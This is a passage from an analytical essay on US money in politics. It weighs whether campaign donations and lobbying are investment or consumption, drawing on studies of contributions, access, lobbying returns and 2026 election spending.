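Corporate spending on federal elections did not surge immediately after *Citizens United*. Public Citizen puts the total since the ruling at $1.7 billion, of which about $1.1 billion came in the 2024 and 2026 cycles. That leaves about $590 million for the seven cycles from 2010 to 2022, or roughly $85 million per cycle. Corporations, unions and associations spent more than four times that average in 2000, even without adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the 2000 figure includes unions, and neither figure includes companies' gifts to groups that hide their donors.

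Total spending did not jump relative to the federal budget either. Campaigns and outside groups spent an estimated $6.3 billion on the 2012 elections, about 0.18 per cent of that year's federal outlays. The share was 0.15 per cent in 2000 and 0.17 per cent in 2026.

Most companies did not want the new freedom. In 2013 the political scientist Raymond La Raja wrote in *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics*, published by Cato Unbound, that the vast majority of corporations had given nothing to a super PAC. He thought the payoff was too small to justify the risk of bad publicity, and added that many companies favour contribution limits for this reason.

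If publicity were the main deterrent, companies could give through non-profits that conceal their donors, and some surely do. But OpenSecrets expects dark money, meaning money whose original donors are undisclosed, to total just over $1.5 billion in 2026, Outlook India reports. Even if all of it came from corporations, corporate election spending would be about $2.1 billion over two years, or 18 per cent of the projected total. That is about $1.1 billion a year, a fifth of what organisations report spending on federal lobbying.

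The big increase came later, and much of it came from rich individuals. In *$1.4 billion in dark money*, Legum (2026) reports that the ten largest known donors gave over $1 billion in the 2026 cycle, while all corporations, listed and private, gave $646 million. By Legum's count, super PACs and hybrid PACs, which combine a super PAC account with an ordinary one, spent $7.4 billion, five times the 2018 figure. Most of the growth therefore came at least eight years after the courts had allowed it, so the rulings made the increase possible, but something else must have caused it.

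Limits on gifts to candidates mainly redirected the money. House and Senate candidates of the two main parties had raised about $3.4 billion by the election, according to USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026), less than half of what super and hybrid PACs spent. Mint reports that Elon Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, which transferred a matching amount to a group supporting Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. Musk could have given Paxton's own campaign at most $3,500 for the general election.

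Britain has a firmer rule, which caps what each party may spend on a general election. In 2024 the cap was £54,010 for each constituency the party contested, or about £34 million for a party standing throughout Great Britain. Labour spent about £30 million, close enough to the cap that it may have held the party's spending down, and the Conservatives spent about £24 million. Two parties at the cap would have spent £68 million together, which is less than 0.006 per cent of a year's public spending and about a thirtieth of the American share. These figures leave out the smaller sums that candidates spend locally.

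Caps can therefore explain part of the difference between the two countries. But the Supreme Court struck down mandatory limits on campaign spending in 1976, so caps cannot explain why American spending is low compared with the stakes.

### What disclosure misses

Dark money usually conceals who gave the money rather than the amount. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the four main super PACs in congressional races took $197.7 million from allied groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026). Those super PACs report what they raise and spend, so the sum is already in the published totals.

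Some political advertising goes unreported. Legum notes that groups need not report a broadcast advertisement that criticises a candidate without urging a vote for or against him, provided it airs more than 60 days before the general election. Digital and postal advertisements of that kind need not be reported whenever they run. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, adds that groups increasingly use unregulated online spending to avoid disclosure. Nobody knows the total, but a generous guess is roughly $0.8 billion a year, as much as all the dark money in the records.

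More spending is probably hidden in lobbying. The law requires a person to register as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time she works for a client. A former senator who plans the strategy and leaves the meetings to colleagues can avoid registering. In 2014 the political scientist James Thurber estimated that the industry took in more than $9 billion a year, when disclosed spending was about $3.2 billion. This is one expert's unaudited estimate. If the same ratio held in 2025, when OpenSecrets counted $5.08 billion, about $9 billion of lobbying spending would have gone unreported.

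Lobbying through trade associations adds little to the known total, because the associations file their own reports and their spending is already counted. Outsiders can't see which members paid, so individual companies look less active than they are.

Spending on jobs for former officials is harder to estimate. An official who hopes to work for a company may favour it while still in office, and the later salary appears in no record of political spending. Only the part of that salary above what the work is worth counts as payment for influence. If companies paid 5,000 former officials $300,000 a year each above that (both numbers are assumptions, and probably high), the cost would be $1.5 billion. Some of these people are also unregistered lobbyists, so adding the two sums counts some money twice.

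There is better evidence that companies use charity to seek political influence. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi (2020) studied grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. Grants to charities in a congressional district rose when the district's representative joined a committee that dealt with matters important to the company. When a representative left Congress, grants to the district fell for a time. PAC contributions followed the same patterns. The evidence is persuasive because a committee appointment gives a company no new commercial or charitable reason to give in that district.

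Bertrand and her colleagues estimate that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 2.5 times annual PAC contributions and 35 per cent of federal lobbying spending. This total is less certain than the pattern they found in foundations' grants, because it assumes that the pattern holds for all corporate giving. If politically motivated charity still equals 35 per cent of federal lobbying spending, it now comes to about $1.8 billion a year.

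### How large would the hidden part have to be?

Estimated hidden spending on advertising, unregistered lobbying, jobs and charity adds up to about $13 billion a year. Recorded spending is about $11 billion, so the true total would be a little more than twice the recorded one.

The hidden spending needed to close the gap depends on the size of the rents and on how much of their value contenders should rationally spend. The table shows this hidden spending as a multiple of recorded spending, for total spending equal to all, half or a tenth of the rent. Half is the model's prediction for two equal rivals when r = 1. The rents are assumed to be 5 per cent of the money at stake, with 1 per cent as a low alternative for the government as a whole.

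| Case | Recorded spending | Assumed rent | To reach the full rent | To reach half | To reach a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal outlays, 5% | $11 billion | $350 billion | 31 times | 15 times | 2.2 times |
| All federal outlays, 1% | $11 billion | $70 billion | 5.3 times | 2.2 times | None needed |
| Health sector, 2025 | $868 million (lobbying only) | $75 billion | 85 times | 42 times | 7.6 times |
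| Defence contractors, 2000 | $132 million (ten times contributions) | $6.7 billion | 50 times | 24 times | 4.1 times |

Hidden spending of 1.2 times the recorded amount is less than needed in every case except the one that requires no hidden spending. Among the others, it comes closest when rents are only 1 per cent of outlays, where it would bring total spending to about a third of the rent. But if rents are that small, there is little paradox in the overall totals even without hidden spending.

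But that belief is hard to defend. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that in 2025 Medicare would pay private insurers $84 billion more to cover their members than it would have spent on the same people in the traditional public programme. Insurers dispute the estimate, and some of the money pays for extra benefits. Still, this one payment rule may be worth more than the $70 billion that the low case assumes for the whole federal government, and the low case also leaves out all rents from regulation.

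The hidden spending would also have to reach someone as income. Thirty-one times the recorded total is about $340 billion a year, more than 1 per cent of the American economy. That would pay $300,000 each to over a million people working to influence the federal government, none of whom appear in the lobbying or campaign records.

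## Are political donations a purchase or a form of consumption?

Legal limits and hidden spending leave most of the gap unexplained, and both explanations assume that donors want a favour in return. Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors instead give to candidates much as they give to charities or public radio, because they care about the cause, find the election exciting or have a friend who asked. Economists call this kind of spending consumption, because the buyer values the thing itself and expects no income from it.

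People who donate as a form of consumption give according to what they can afford, regardless of the size of the federal budget. If most election money is given this way, it is not an investment, and its small size next to public spending is no more puzzling than that of cinema ticket sales. Rhodes, Schaffner and La Raja (2016), in *Financial Capacity and Strategic Investors in an Era of Deregulation*, called consumption the dominant explanation in political science for why individuals give.

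### Where campaign money comes from

Ansolabehere and colleagues estimate that individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections. Most of the rest came from the treasuries of companies, unions and associations, and $235 million was public money. The $2.4 billion includes $600 million that individuals gave to PACs. Counting that as interest-group money lowers the individual share from 80 to 60 per cent, still a majority.

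Most political donations in 2000 were small. Surveys suggest that about a tenth of American adults, or 21 million people, gave that year, which puts the average at $115 per donor. A donor cannot expect to buy a tax break with $115. But the average does not show how concentrated the giving was. If 200,000 donors had given $6,000 each, for example, they would have supplied half the money, and the other 20.8 million would have averaged $58.

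Candidates who need more money also turn mainly to small donors. In House races won by 30 points or more, individuals supplied 48 per cent of campaign funds and PACs 46 per cent. In races won by less than five points, the shares were 60 and 31 per cent, and gifts of less than $500 accounted for most of the difference. The pattern is stronger in Senate races. In the 1990s, a typical Senate race cost $24 million in California and $2 million in a small state, but PACs gave only about $2 million in California, compared with $950,000 in Wyoming and North Dakota.

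Ordinary donors who ask for nothing in return weaken an interest group's bargaining position. Suppose a PAC offers a candidate $10,000. She can also raise $10,000 from a hundred people who give $100 each, so the PAC's cheque saves her only the effort of reaching them. She has no reason to concede more than that effort is worth. On this account, interest groups spend little because their money buys little influence.

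Some donors behave like investors. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Snyder, which found that PACs with economic interests gave in proportion to a candidate's chance of winning, while individuals and ideological PACs did not. This pattern makes sense for investors, who gain little from backing a loser, whereas a supporter may give most when her candidate is in trouble. *Donations to Political Parties*, a study of German data from 1994 to 2014, also found that corporations acted more like investors than individuals did. Both results are consistent with the consumption account as long as investors supply only a small part of the money.

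### Does giving follow income or government?

If donors are consumers, total giving should rise with people's incomes, and if they are investors, it should rise with the amount that government has to distribute. National figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because income per head and federal spending per head have grown almost exactly in step.

Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore studied elections for state governor from 1976 to 2000. Because campaign laws differ between states, the researchers compared each state with itself over time. When income per head rose by 1 per cent, campaign spending per head rose by about 1.17 per cent. After allowing for income, state government spending had no effect on campaign spending (the estimate was −0.09). Close races drew far more money than safe ones.

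The estimates are less precise than the contrast between them suggests. Given their standard errors, the data are consistent with an income effect anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.2 and a government spending effect anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. An effect of 0.5 would mean that campaign spending rose by about two-fifths when a state's budget doubled, which would fit the view that donations are an investment. Income and state spending also moved closely together within states, so their effects are hard to separate. And a state's budget is a poor measure of what donors might buy, since it leaves out licences, electricity prices and other rents from regulation.

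Another check is how much rich people give. In the 1997–98 election cycle, 94 top executives at twelve large companies gave an average of $7,500 each, or about 0.05 per cent of their annual pay. Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that Americans as a whole spent almost the same share of national income, 0.04 per cent, on the 2000 campaigns. The two figures probably match only because they cover different periods. The executives' figure is annual, but the national one seems to divide two years of campaign money by one year's income. On an annual basis the national share would be about 0.02 per cent, so the executives' share was two and a half times as large. They also gave $3,000 of the $7,500 to their own employers' PACs, which is an odd choice for someone giving purely from political enthusiasm.

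The way people trade political gifts against charitable ones is better evidence that donations are a form of consumption. After the attacks of September 2001, political contributions fell sharply for a month as donors gave to relief charities instead. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2024) conclude, in a passage quoted by the Capital Research Center, that concern for others drives small political donations, since such gifts have practically no chance of influencing a politician.

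The comparison with charity works less well for companies. In 1998 fifteen large corporations gave $1,611 million to charity and $16 million to campaigns, which Ansolabehere and colleagues take as a sign that political giving is a minor part of corporate good works. But Bertrand and her colleagues later estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charity is politically motivated. If that share applied to these fifteen firms, their charity included about $100 million of political spending, six times what they gave to campaigns.

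### Campaign spending as a share of the economy

If political donations are a form of consumption, we would expect campaign spending to be a steady share of national income. From 1912 to 2000, presidential campaigns cost roughly the same small fraction of American GDP. In the 1880s and 1890s, they cost about three times that share. The drop came when the secret ballot made it nearly impossible to buy votes and civil service reform weakened the party machines, so some of the earlier spending was probably a purchase.

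The table extends the comparison to 2026. It uses the election totals given earlier, except for 2022, which is calculated from OpenSecrets' statement that spending has risen by nearly 30 per cent since then. Each total covers a two-year cycle, and the last column divides it by one year's GDP.

| Election | Type | Campaign spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Presidential | $3 billion | 0.03% |
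| 2012 | Presidential | $6.3 billion | 0.039% |
| 2022 | Midterm | about $9.2 billion | 0.035% |
| 2026 | Midterm | $11.9 billion (projected) | 0.04% |

The share has risen by about a third since 2000, which understates the change because midterms normally cost less than presidential elections. The economy has roughly tripled over that time, while the federal budget and election spending have both grown faster. Two elections are too few to prove much, but campaign spending has grown more in line with the size of government than with income over this period.

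### Executives with something to gain

In 2007 the political scientists Sanford Gordon, Catherine Hafer and Dimitri Landa devised a way to test whether individual donors give as an investment. Suppose two executives each earn $2 million a year, one entirely in salary and the other half in salary and half in company shares. A policy that raises the share price by 10 per cent is worth $100,000 to the second and nothing to the first. The second should therefore give more if donations are a purchase, but the two should give the same amount if they give for pleasure.

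Chief executives were more likely to donate when their pay depended more on the company's performance, according to the summary of *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?* (Teso, 2022). This is evidence that donations are a purchase only if the executives being compared are otherwise alike. Heads of large firms tend to have both more performance pay and more money, and the consumption account predicts that richer people give more. *Mixing Motives*, a later study of executives' donations, supports the purchase account more directly. It found that most of executives' giving is strategic, though a substantial part is expressive, and that the balance varies with how far pay depends on performance, the size of the firm and its exposure to political risk.

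Teso's study avoids the problem of comparing different people. He collected the campaign donations of 401,557 directors and senior executives of 14,807 American companies from 1999 to 2018. Two-fifths of them gave at least once, and together they supplied 19 per cent of all recorded federal donations in that period. He identified the three issues on which each industry spent most on lobbying and the congressional committees that handle them. He then tracked how donations changed when a legislator joined or left a committee that mattered to a donor's company.

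Company leaders were 84 per cent more likely to give to legislators on the relevant committees than to others. Much of that gap could reflect taste, since a banker may like politicians who take an interest in banking. So Teso compared each leader's gifts to the same legislator at different times, and controlled for changes in the legislator's general appeal to donors and the leader's overall generosity. A seat on a relevant committee still raised the chance of a gift by 11 per cent, which accounts for 13 per cent of the original gap.

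The pattern of the 11 per cent increase is hard to explain by taste. The increase was 20 per cent for committee members from the majority party, who control the agenda, and larger still for committee chairs. It was zero for members from the minority party, although they presumably care about the same subjects. The increase appeared when a legislator joined the committee and disappeared when she left, with no drift beforehand. Teso also cites a 2017 finding by Richter and Werner that chief executives became more likely to give to candidates their company's PAC had supported after those candidates announced they would no longer accept PAC money. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2015), in *Motivations for Corporate Political Activity*, found that executives give to the same candidates as the company's PAC, especially to those who matter most to the firm.

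Teso estimates that without the influence motive, company leaders would have given members of Congress $20 million less over the whole period, or about 2 per cent of the $1.08 billion they gave in all. He describes the $20 million as a lower bound, because a legislator can help a company without sitting on the right committee. The estimate may also be low because nearly half of committee appointments lasted as long as the legislator appears in the data. A leader who backed such a legislator throughout counts as a loyal supporter, even if the committee seat was the only reason for the donations.

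The working paper also estimates that the leaders' $20 million in strategic giving equalled about 53 per cent of the $37.6 million given by their companies' PACs. That PAC total looks far too small, since all PACs together gave candidates some $260 million in the 2000 cycle alone, and almost half of active PACs belonged to corporations. The abstract of the published article, *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* (Teso 2025), keeps the $20 million figure but omits the 53 per cent.

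Even if the true figure were ten times the estimate, other motives would still account for four-fifths of what corporate leaders gave to Congress. The evidence therefore shows that some individual donors are buying something, which Ansolabehere and colleagues doubted, but not that purchases make up much of the money.

### Small donors and megadonors in 2026

The change in who gives is the harder challenge to the consumption account. In 2000, 21 million people gave $2.4 billion, or about $4.5 billion in today's money. By mid-October 2026, forty people had given $2.4 billion, an average of $60 million each and a fifth of the projected cost of the elections.

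Small donors still matter to candidates' own campaigns. Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* reports that individuals supplied 78 per cent of the money that congressional candidates raised in 2018, up from 70 per cent in 2000. If the share was the same in 2026, individuals gave House and Senate candidates about $2.7 billion, or 22 per cent of the projected total. Small donors gave less than this directly, because the figure includes people who gave the legal maximum of $7,000. Some small donors also give to parties and outside groups, but the direct gifts of millions of people were worth only slightly more than the gifts of forty people.

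Elon Musk was the largest donor, and press reports of his total range from $366 million to $515 million, mostly because they cover different dates and kinds of gift. The lowest figure comes from IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Has Spent $366 Million in 2026 Midterm Cycle* (2026), which appeared in October and seems to count gifts only to the end of September. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) gives $445.6 million up to 14 October, including money from a non-profit that Musk controls but excluding gifts to groups that do not file with the FEC. A *New York Times* count that added state filings reached $474 million, according to *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

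FEC filings in early December showed a further $40.9 million in donations from Musk. Adding this to the count of $445.6 million gives the $486 million in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Adding it to the *New York Times* count gives the $515 million in Infobae's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026). The two totals are consistent, and the $29 million difference is probably state-level giving, such as the $10 million that went to the Republican Governors Association. Musk's super PAC later returned $20.3 million to him, which the $515 million does not subtract, according to UA.News' *Musk przekazał ponad 515 mln dolarów republikanom w USA* (2026). His net giving was about $495 million, or 4 per cent of the projected cost of the elections.

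That sum is compatible with consumption. Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion again in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026), so he gave about 0.05 per cent of it, the equivalent of $100 for someone with $200,000 in savings and property. The sum is equally compatible with investment. If a hostile Congress could cut the value of his companies by 1 per cent, he stood to lose up to $10 billion, and spending $495 million would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that loss by five percentage points.

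His reaction to the result suggests that he wanted more than the pleasure of taking part. Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, and he later said he would probably have spent less if he could go back. But this regret doesn't show whether he wanted profits or policies he believes in. A donor who spends millions to change the law on abortion or immigration is neither seeking a rent nor simply enjoying the campaign, so the donation doesn't clearly fit as either investment or consumption. Ansolabehere and colleagues concede that it is unclear what evidence would separate consumption from rent seeking.

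Whatever the donors' motive, gifts of this size weaken the argument that small donors protect politicians from large ones. In Michigan's 2026 Senate race, the Republican Mike Rogers raised about $23 million in direct contributions while outside groups spent $169 million to support him, Outlook India reports. He would have needed about 1.7 million more gifts of $100 to replace that support. A candidate like him can refuse a PAC's $10,000 without much trouble, but cannot easily ignore the few people who pay for most of the advertising. Ansolabehere and colleagues anticipated a mild form of this problem. They wrote that contributions might act like weighted votes, tilting policy towards the preferences of richer people even if no donor asks for anything.

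Some large gifts are plainly purchases. The cryptocurrency companies Ripple and Coinbase together gave $63 million to super PACs that promote their industry. Consumption still explains why the typical donor gives in 2026, but it is no longer clear that it explains most of the money donated.

### Why the account does not cover lobbying

The largest gap in the account is lobbying, on which interest groups spent $3 billion in 1997–98, about ten times the $300 million they gave through PACs. *Avenues of influence on the political expenditures of corporations* reports a similar ratio for companies and interprets it as a sign that they care more about lawmaking than about who wins elections. Teso cites an estimate that 95 per cent of listed American companies have never given to a candidate.

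Lobbying is difficult to see as consumption. A company that hires lawyers to argue over a depreciation rule is not doing it for enjoyment. Lobbying also responds to what government is deciding, as the 42 per cent rise in trade filings in 2025 showed. However, Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that managers may enjoy PAC events, where they meet famous politicians and feel part of the Washington establishment, and some lobbying budgets may pay for similar pleasures.

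Lobbying also casts doubt on the evidence from GDP. Spending on it totalled $3 billion over the two years 1997–98, or about 0.017 per cent of GDP a year, and $5.08 billion in 2025, which was again about 0.017 per cent. Lobbying is clearly meant to influence policy, so a constant share of GDP is weak evidence that campaign money has some other purpose.

Excluding donors who give as a form of consumption also makes the Tullock paradox worse. Lobbying in 2025 plus half of what corporations spent on the 2026 elections comes to about $5.4 billion a year, half of the $11 billion in total recorded spending. Rent seekers therefore spend 77 cents for every $1,000 in the federal budget, instead of $1.60. Some rich individuals are also rent seekers, but including all of Musk's giving would add only about $250 million a year.

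Small donors also cannot explain why companies do not lobby more. They weaken a PAC because their money is a perfect substitute for its money. But a lobbyist offers a legislator things that small donations cannot replace, such as a draft amendment or an estimate of how many jobs a tax would eliminate in her district.

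## Does another dollar buy much policy?

Companies lobby because they expect to gain from it, so taste doesn't explain their small budgets. Companies may spend little because another dollar would gain them almost nothing. Money could affect policy by changing how legislators vote, paying for lobbyists' work before a vote, or helping to decide who gets elected. All three effects are hard to measure because interest groups prefer to help legislators who already agree with them and candidates who are likely to win, so spending and success are correlated even where the spending achieves nothing.

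### Contributions and votes in Congress

Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC contributions change how members of Congress vote. A typical study estimates how members' votes on one or more bills vary with the money they received, after controlling for party, ideology and district. In three out of four estimates, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor.

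That ratio varies a good deal between studies. The 34 studies for which the survey gives counts contain 472 estimates, and 124 of them, or 26 per cent, show a significant effect in the expected direction. If money never mattered and the methods were sound, chance would produce about 12. Four large studies supply more than half of the estimates but only 31 of the 124 significant effects. In the other 30 studies, the share is 41 per cent. The broadest study found six effects in 100 estimates on a variety of issues, while two studies by Stratmann of farm votes found 21 in 30. Money may matter more on narrow questions, or researchers may be more likely to publish a narrow study when it finds an effect.

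Most of these studies cannot show whether money changed votes or went to members who already voted the donors' way. Ansolabehere and colleagues tried to separate the two with their own data. They related House members' scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to the PAC money each member received from 1978 to 1994. The Chamber picks 12 to 20 important bills in each Congress and scores every member from 0 to 100 by how often he or she votes its way. The table shows how many points the score changed with PAC money in three increasingly strict comparisons.

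| Who is compared | $60,000 more from corporate PACs | $50,000 more from labour PACs | Republican instead of Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the same party in similar districts | +1.9 | −5.7 | +33 |
| Members of the same party in the same district at different times | +0.4 | −2.2 | +41 |
| The same member at different times | +0.1 | −0.7 | Not applicable |

Each sum is large, roughly one standard deviation, but even in the loosest comparison it matters far less than party. When each member is compared only with their own record, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Scores from five other organisations, including a union federation and an environmental group, gave similar results.

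The strictest comparison can detect only the effect of changes in money. If a member receives $50,000 from business before every election and votes with business every time, there is no change to measure, and the method attributes the votes to the member's own convictions. The bills the Chamber chooses are also the ones that parties and voters watch most closely, and a donor should have the least influence on those.

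The best evidence on the other side again comes from the sugar industry. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2023) examines two nearly identical amendments to cut back the sugar programme. The first failed narrowly in 2013, by 206 to 221. The industry then raised its contributions to House incumbents by more than half, adjusted for inflation, and in 2018 the second amendment failed by 137 to 278. The main estimate uses only the 93 districts whose vote changed. In those districts, a member's chance of voting for reform was 75 per cent with no sugar money and 20 per cent with $15,500. The effect also appears among the 53 members who voted both times and switched.

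On these figures, it cost about $28,000 to move one vote. Reformers were eight votes short in 2013, so if their money had worked equally well, about $225,000 would have passed an amendment against a programme that costs consumers at least $3 billion a year. The three largest American candy companies together gave House incumbents $152,900 in 2018, compared with $5.2 million from the sugar industry.

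The estimate is open to doubt because 79 of the 93 switches went towards the sugar industry while the industry's giving was rising. The study did not control for the year of the vote, so anything else that made the House friendlier to sugar between 2013 and 2018, such as pressure from party leaders to protect the farm bill, would look like an effect of money. The industry may also have given most to new members who had already signalled their support. Still, Grier and colleagues compared the same districts on the same question, as critics of the older studies had asked, and found a large effect, so the 2003 survey is not enough to conclude that contributions never change votes.

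### Do firms gain when their candidate wins?

Legislators can help donors in ways other than voting, so Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, looked at share prices, which should reflect any help that affects a firm's profits. They collected data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades, and picked out races in which a firm had given to only one of the candidates and the result was close enough to be largely a matter of luck. If politicians repay donors, the shares of firms whose candidate barely won should rise relative to those of firms whose candidate barely lost.

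They found no difference. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report the same result for Senate and governors' races, for large and small firms, and for elections before and after *Citizens United*. They also used betting markets to track candidates' chances during Senate campaigns, and again the firms' share prices hardly responded. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, a sympathetic account from an association with an interest in the result, concedes that the study has limited data from after 2010.

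The researchers can rule out a gain of more than 0.3 per cent of a firm's value. For a firm worth $10 billion, the gain could still be $30 million, three thousand times the $10,000 that its PAC may give a candidate. Share prices are too noisy to show whether a contribution of that size pays. The method also measures only what a firm gains when the candidate it backed wins rather than the rival. If the firm could buy favours from either of them with another cheque after the election, the method would find no gain even though the firm's money bought favours.

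Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used almost the same method on special elections, which fill vacant seats. He found that firms backing the winner gained 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of their value relative to firms backing the loser. For the $10 billion firm, that would be $170 million to $680 million from one seat in Congress. Special elections are few, so a few unusual weeks on the stock market can produce such a gap, and the estimate from 19,000 elections deserves more weight.

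Firms in Brazil do seem to gain when a candidate they fund wins. According to *The Spoils of Victory* (2015), public-works companies that donated to a winning candidate of the ruling Workers' Party received extra government contracts worth at least 14 times their contributions. But that is revenue, from which a builder must pay for concrete and labour. At the 14-fold minimum, its profit margin must exceed about 7 per cent to cover the donation, or about 14 per cent if it also gives the same amount to losing candidates.

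Stock price reactions to changes in the law give mixed evidence on whether political spending benefits firms. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* finds that the shares of affected firms did not move when regulators and courts made decisions that altered hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* reports that firms with heavier lobbying lost more value around the passage of a 2007 law that tightened lobbying rules. But Congress passed that law in the summer when credit markets began to seize up, and banks were among the heavy lobbyists, so the credit crisis may explain some of those losses.

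### What a donation does for access

Contributions might buy access to legislators even if they do not buy votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House offices, all held by one party, each to meet about a dozen CREDO members from the district who wanted a chemical banned. All of these members had given to political campaigns. Emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "local campaign donors", while otherwise identical emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

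About half of the offices in each group agreed to some kind of meeting, but the donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5 per cent of offices, compared with 2.4 per cent for the constituents. Including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff raises the figures to 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments.

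The percentages are based on small numbers. Eight donor groups and three constituent groups saw the member or chief of staff. Five donor groups and three constituent groups met with members themselves, a difference that chance could more easily produce. The experiment also can't show why the word "donors" worked. Offices may have hoped for a contribution, or they may have assumed that donors know and care more about policy. Kalla and Broockman note that earlier work on access, including an experiment by Chin, Bond and Geva in 2000, had mostly found no advantage for contributors.

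The access also had no measurable effect on policy. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in both groups, and the House never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, the study could have missed a modest effect. The experiment does show that improving access can take little effort, since changing two phrases in an email was enough. But a half-hour meeting does little if the legislator has already decided.

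### Lobbying as help for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about many issues but have time to work on only a few. A lobbyist who provides research, draft text and a count of likely votes saves a legislator time on one of them, so she does more on it without changing her opinion. If lobbying worked by exchange or persuasion, lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators instead.

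Suppose a representative wants to extend a tax credit for solar panels. The amendment needs 200 hours of drafting, cost estimates and negotiation, and her staff can spare 50. If the solar industry's lobbyists supply the other 150 hours, she can offer an amendment she already wanted. At $300 an hour, their help costs $45,000. Giving the same help to an opponent of the credit would achieve nothing, because he has no use for it.

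In this model, the first $45,000 is valuable and the next $45,000 is nearly worthless, since the amendment needs no more hours. The number of allies with a seat on the right committee limits how often a lobby can do this. Roll-call studies would miss the effect, because the representative votes as she would have without the help. Hall and Frank Wayman offer some direct evidence in a 1990 study of three House committees, which found that contributions were associated with more committee work by members who already favoured the donor. But this evidence has the usual weakness that the same pattern would appear if donors gave to their most active allies.

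Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues (2009) found in *Lobbying and Policy Change* that a side's resources were only weakly related to its success. They drew 98 policy issues at random from those lobbyists were working on, interviewed the main advocates, and followed each issue for four years. On most of the issues, policy had not changed at all by the end.

This is close to the test that could separate the two explanations for low spending. If responsiveness (the r of the contest model) were near 1, the side with far more money would have won nearly every time, but it did not. The test is imperfect because a rich organisation may spend little on a particular issue, and many sides were coalitions of rich and poor groups. Baumgartner and his co-authors also argue that existing policy reflects the power of those who won earlier fights. A bank that has had favourable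 rules for thirty years needs only to prevent change, and its success would be recorded in a four-year study as no change.

### How much energy lobbying shifts a bill's chances

The most detailed estimates for lobbying come from Kang (2015), *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. She collected all 538 energy policies that members of the 2007–08 Congress put into bills other than annual spending bills. She tracked policies instead of bills because a provision can move from one bill to another. A solar energy tax credit failed in an energy bill but became law in the 2008 bank rescue. For each policy, she identified which of four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, renewables) had lobbied for or against it.

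A policy became law 23 per cent of the time when all four coalitions lobbied on it, and 0.6 per cent of the time when at least one stayed out. Most of that gap is probably selection rather than an effect of lobbying, because lobbyists turn up where a bill is moving. The rate was higher when supporters and opponents both lobbied (14 per cent) than when only supporters did (8 per cent), the opposite of what we would expect if lobbying caused the difference.

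To correct for selection, Kang estimated a contest model in which every policy has some chance of passing without lobbying, each coalition decides whether to take part, and participants then choose budgets. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points on average, and by 0.4 at most. Opposing lobbies cancelled about a fifth of each other's effect. Without opposition, spending $3 million in support of a policy would raise its chance of passing by 0.05 points. Spending the same amount against it would lower the chance by about 1.2 points, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero, and the gap between support and opposition disappears under a different formula.

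Lobbying was still profitable. Kang estimates the average return at 137 to 152 per cent, because the policies are so valuable. The average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. At that value, raising the chance of the coalition's preferred outcome by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $800,000.

These numbers depend on the assumption that every coalition spends on lobbying until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar. Firms report their total lobbying budgets but not what they spend on each provision, so Kang used this assumption to divide the totals. She inferred the value of the policies from the same model. If companies misjudge their chances, or their lobbyists talk them into spending too much, the estimated values and returns would be too high. Congress specified how much the government could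 spend on 27 policies, and the average of $736 million supports her estimates because it is close to the model's $770 million for the average policy aimed at renewable energy. The estimates are still imprecise, with a range of 80 to 319 per cent for the coal coalition's return.

### Campaign spending and voters

Donors who cannot change a legislator's mind can try to replace the legislator by funding an opponent's advertising and canvassing. Steven Levitt (1994) estimated the effect of campaign spending on votes by studying House candidates who faced the same opponent more than once, since comparing two contests between the same people removes most differences in their quality. An extra $100,000, worth about $250,000 today, added roughly a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share. By that estimate, a PAC that gave $10,000, the maximum at the time, added about a thirtieth of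 a point.

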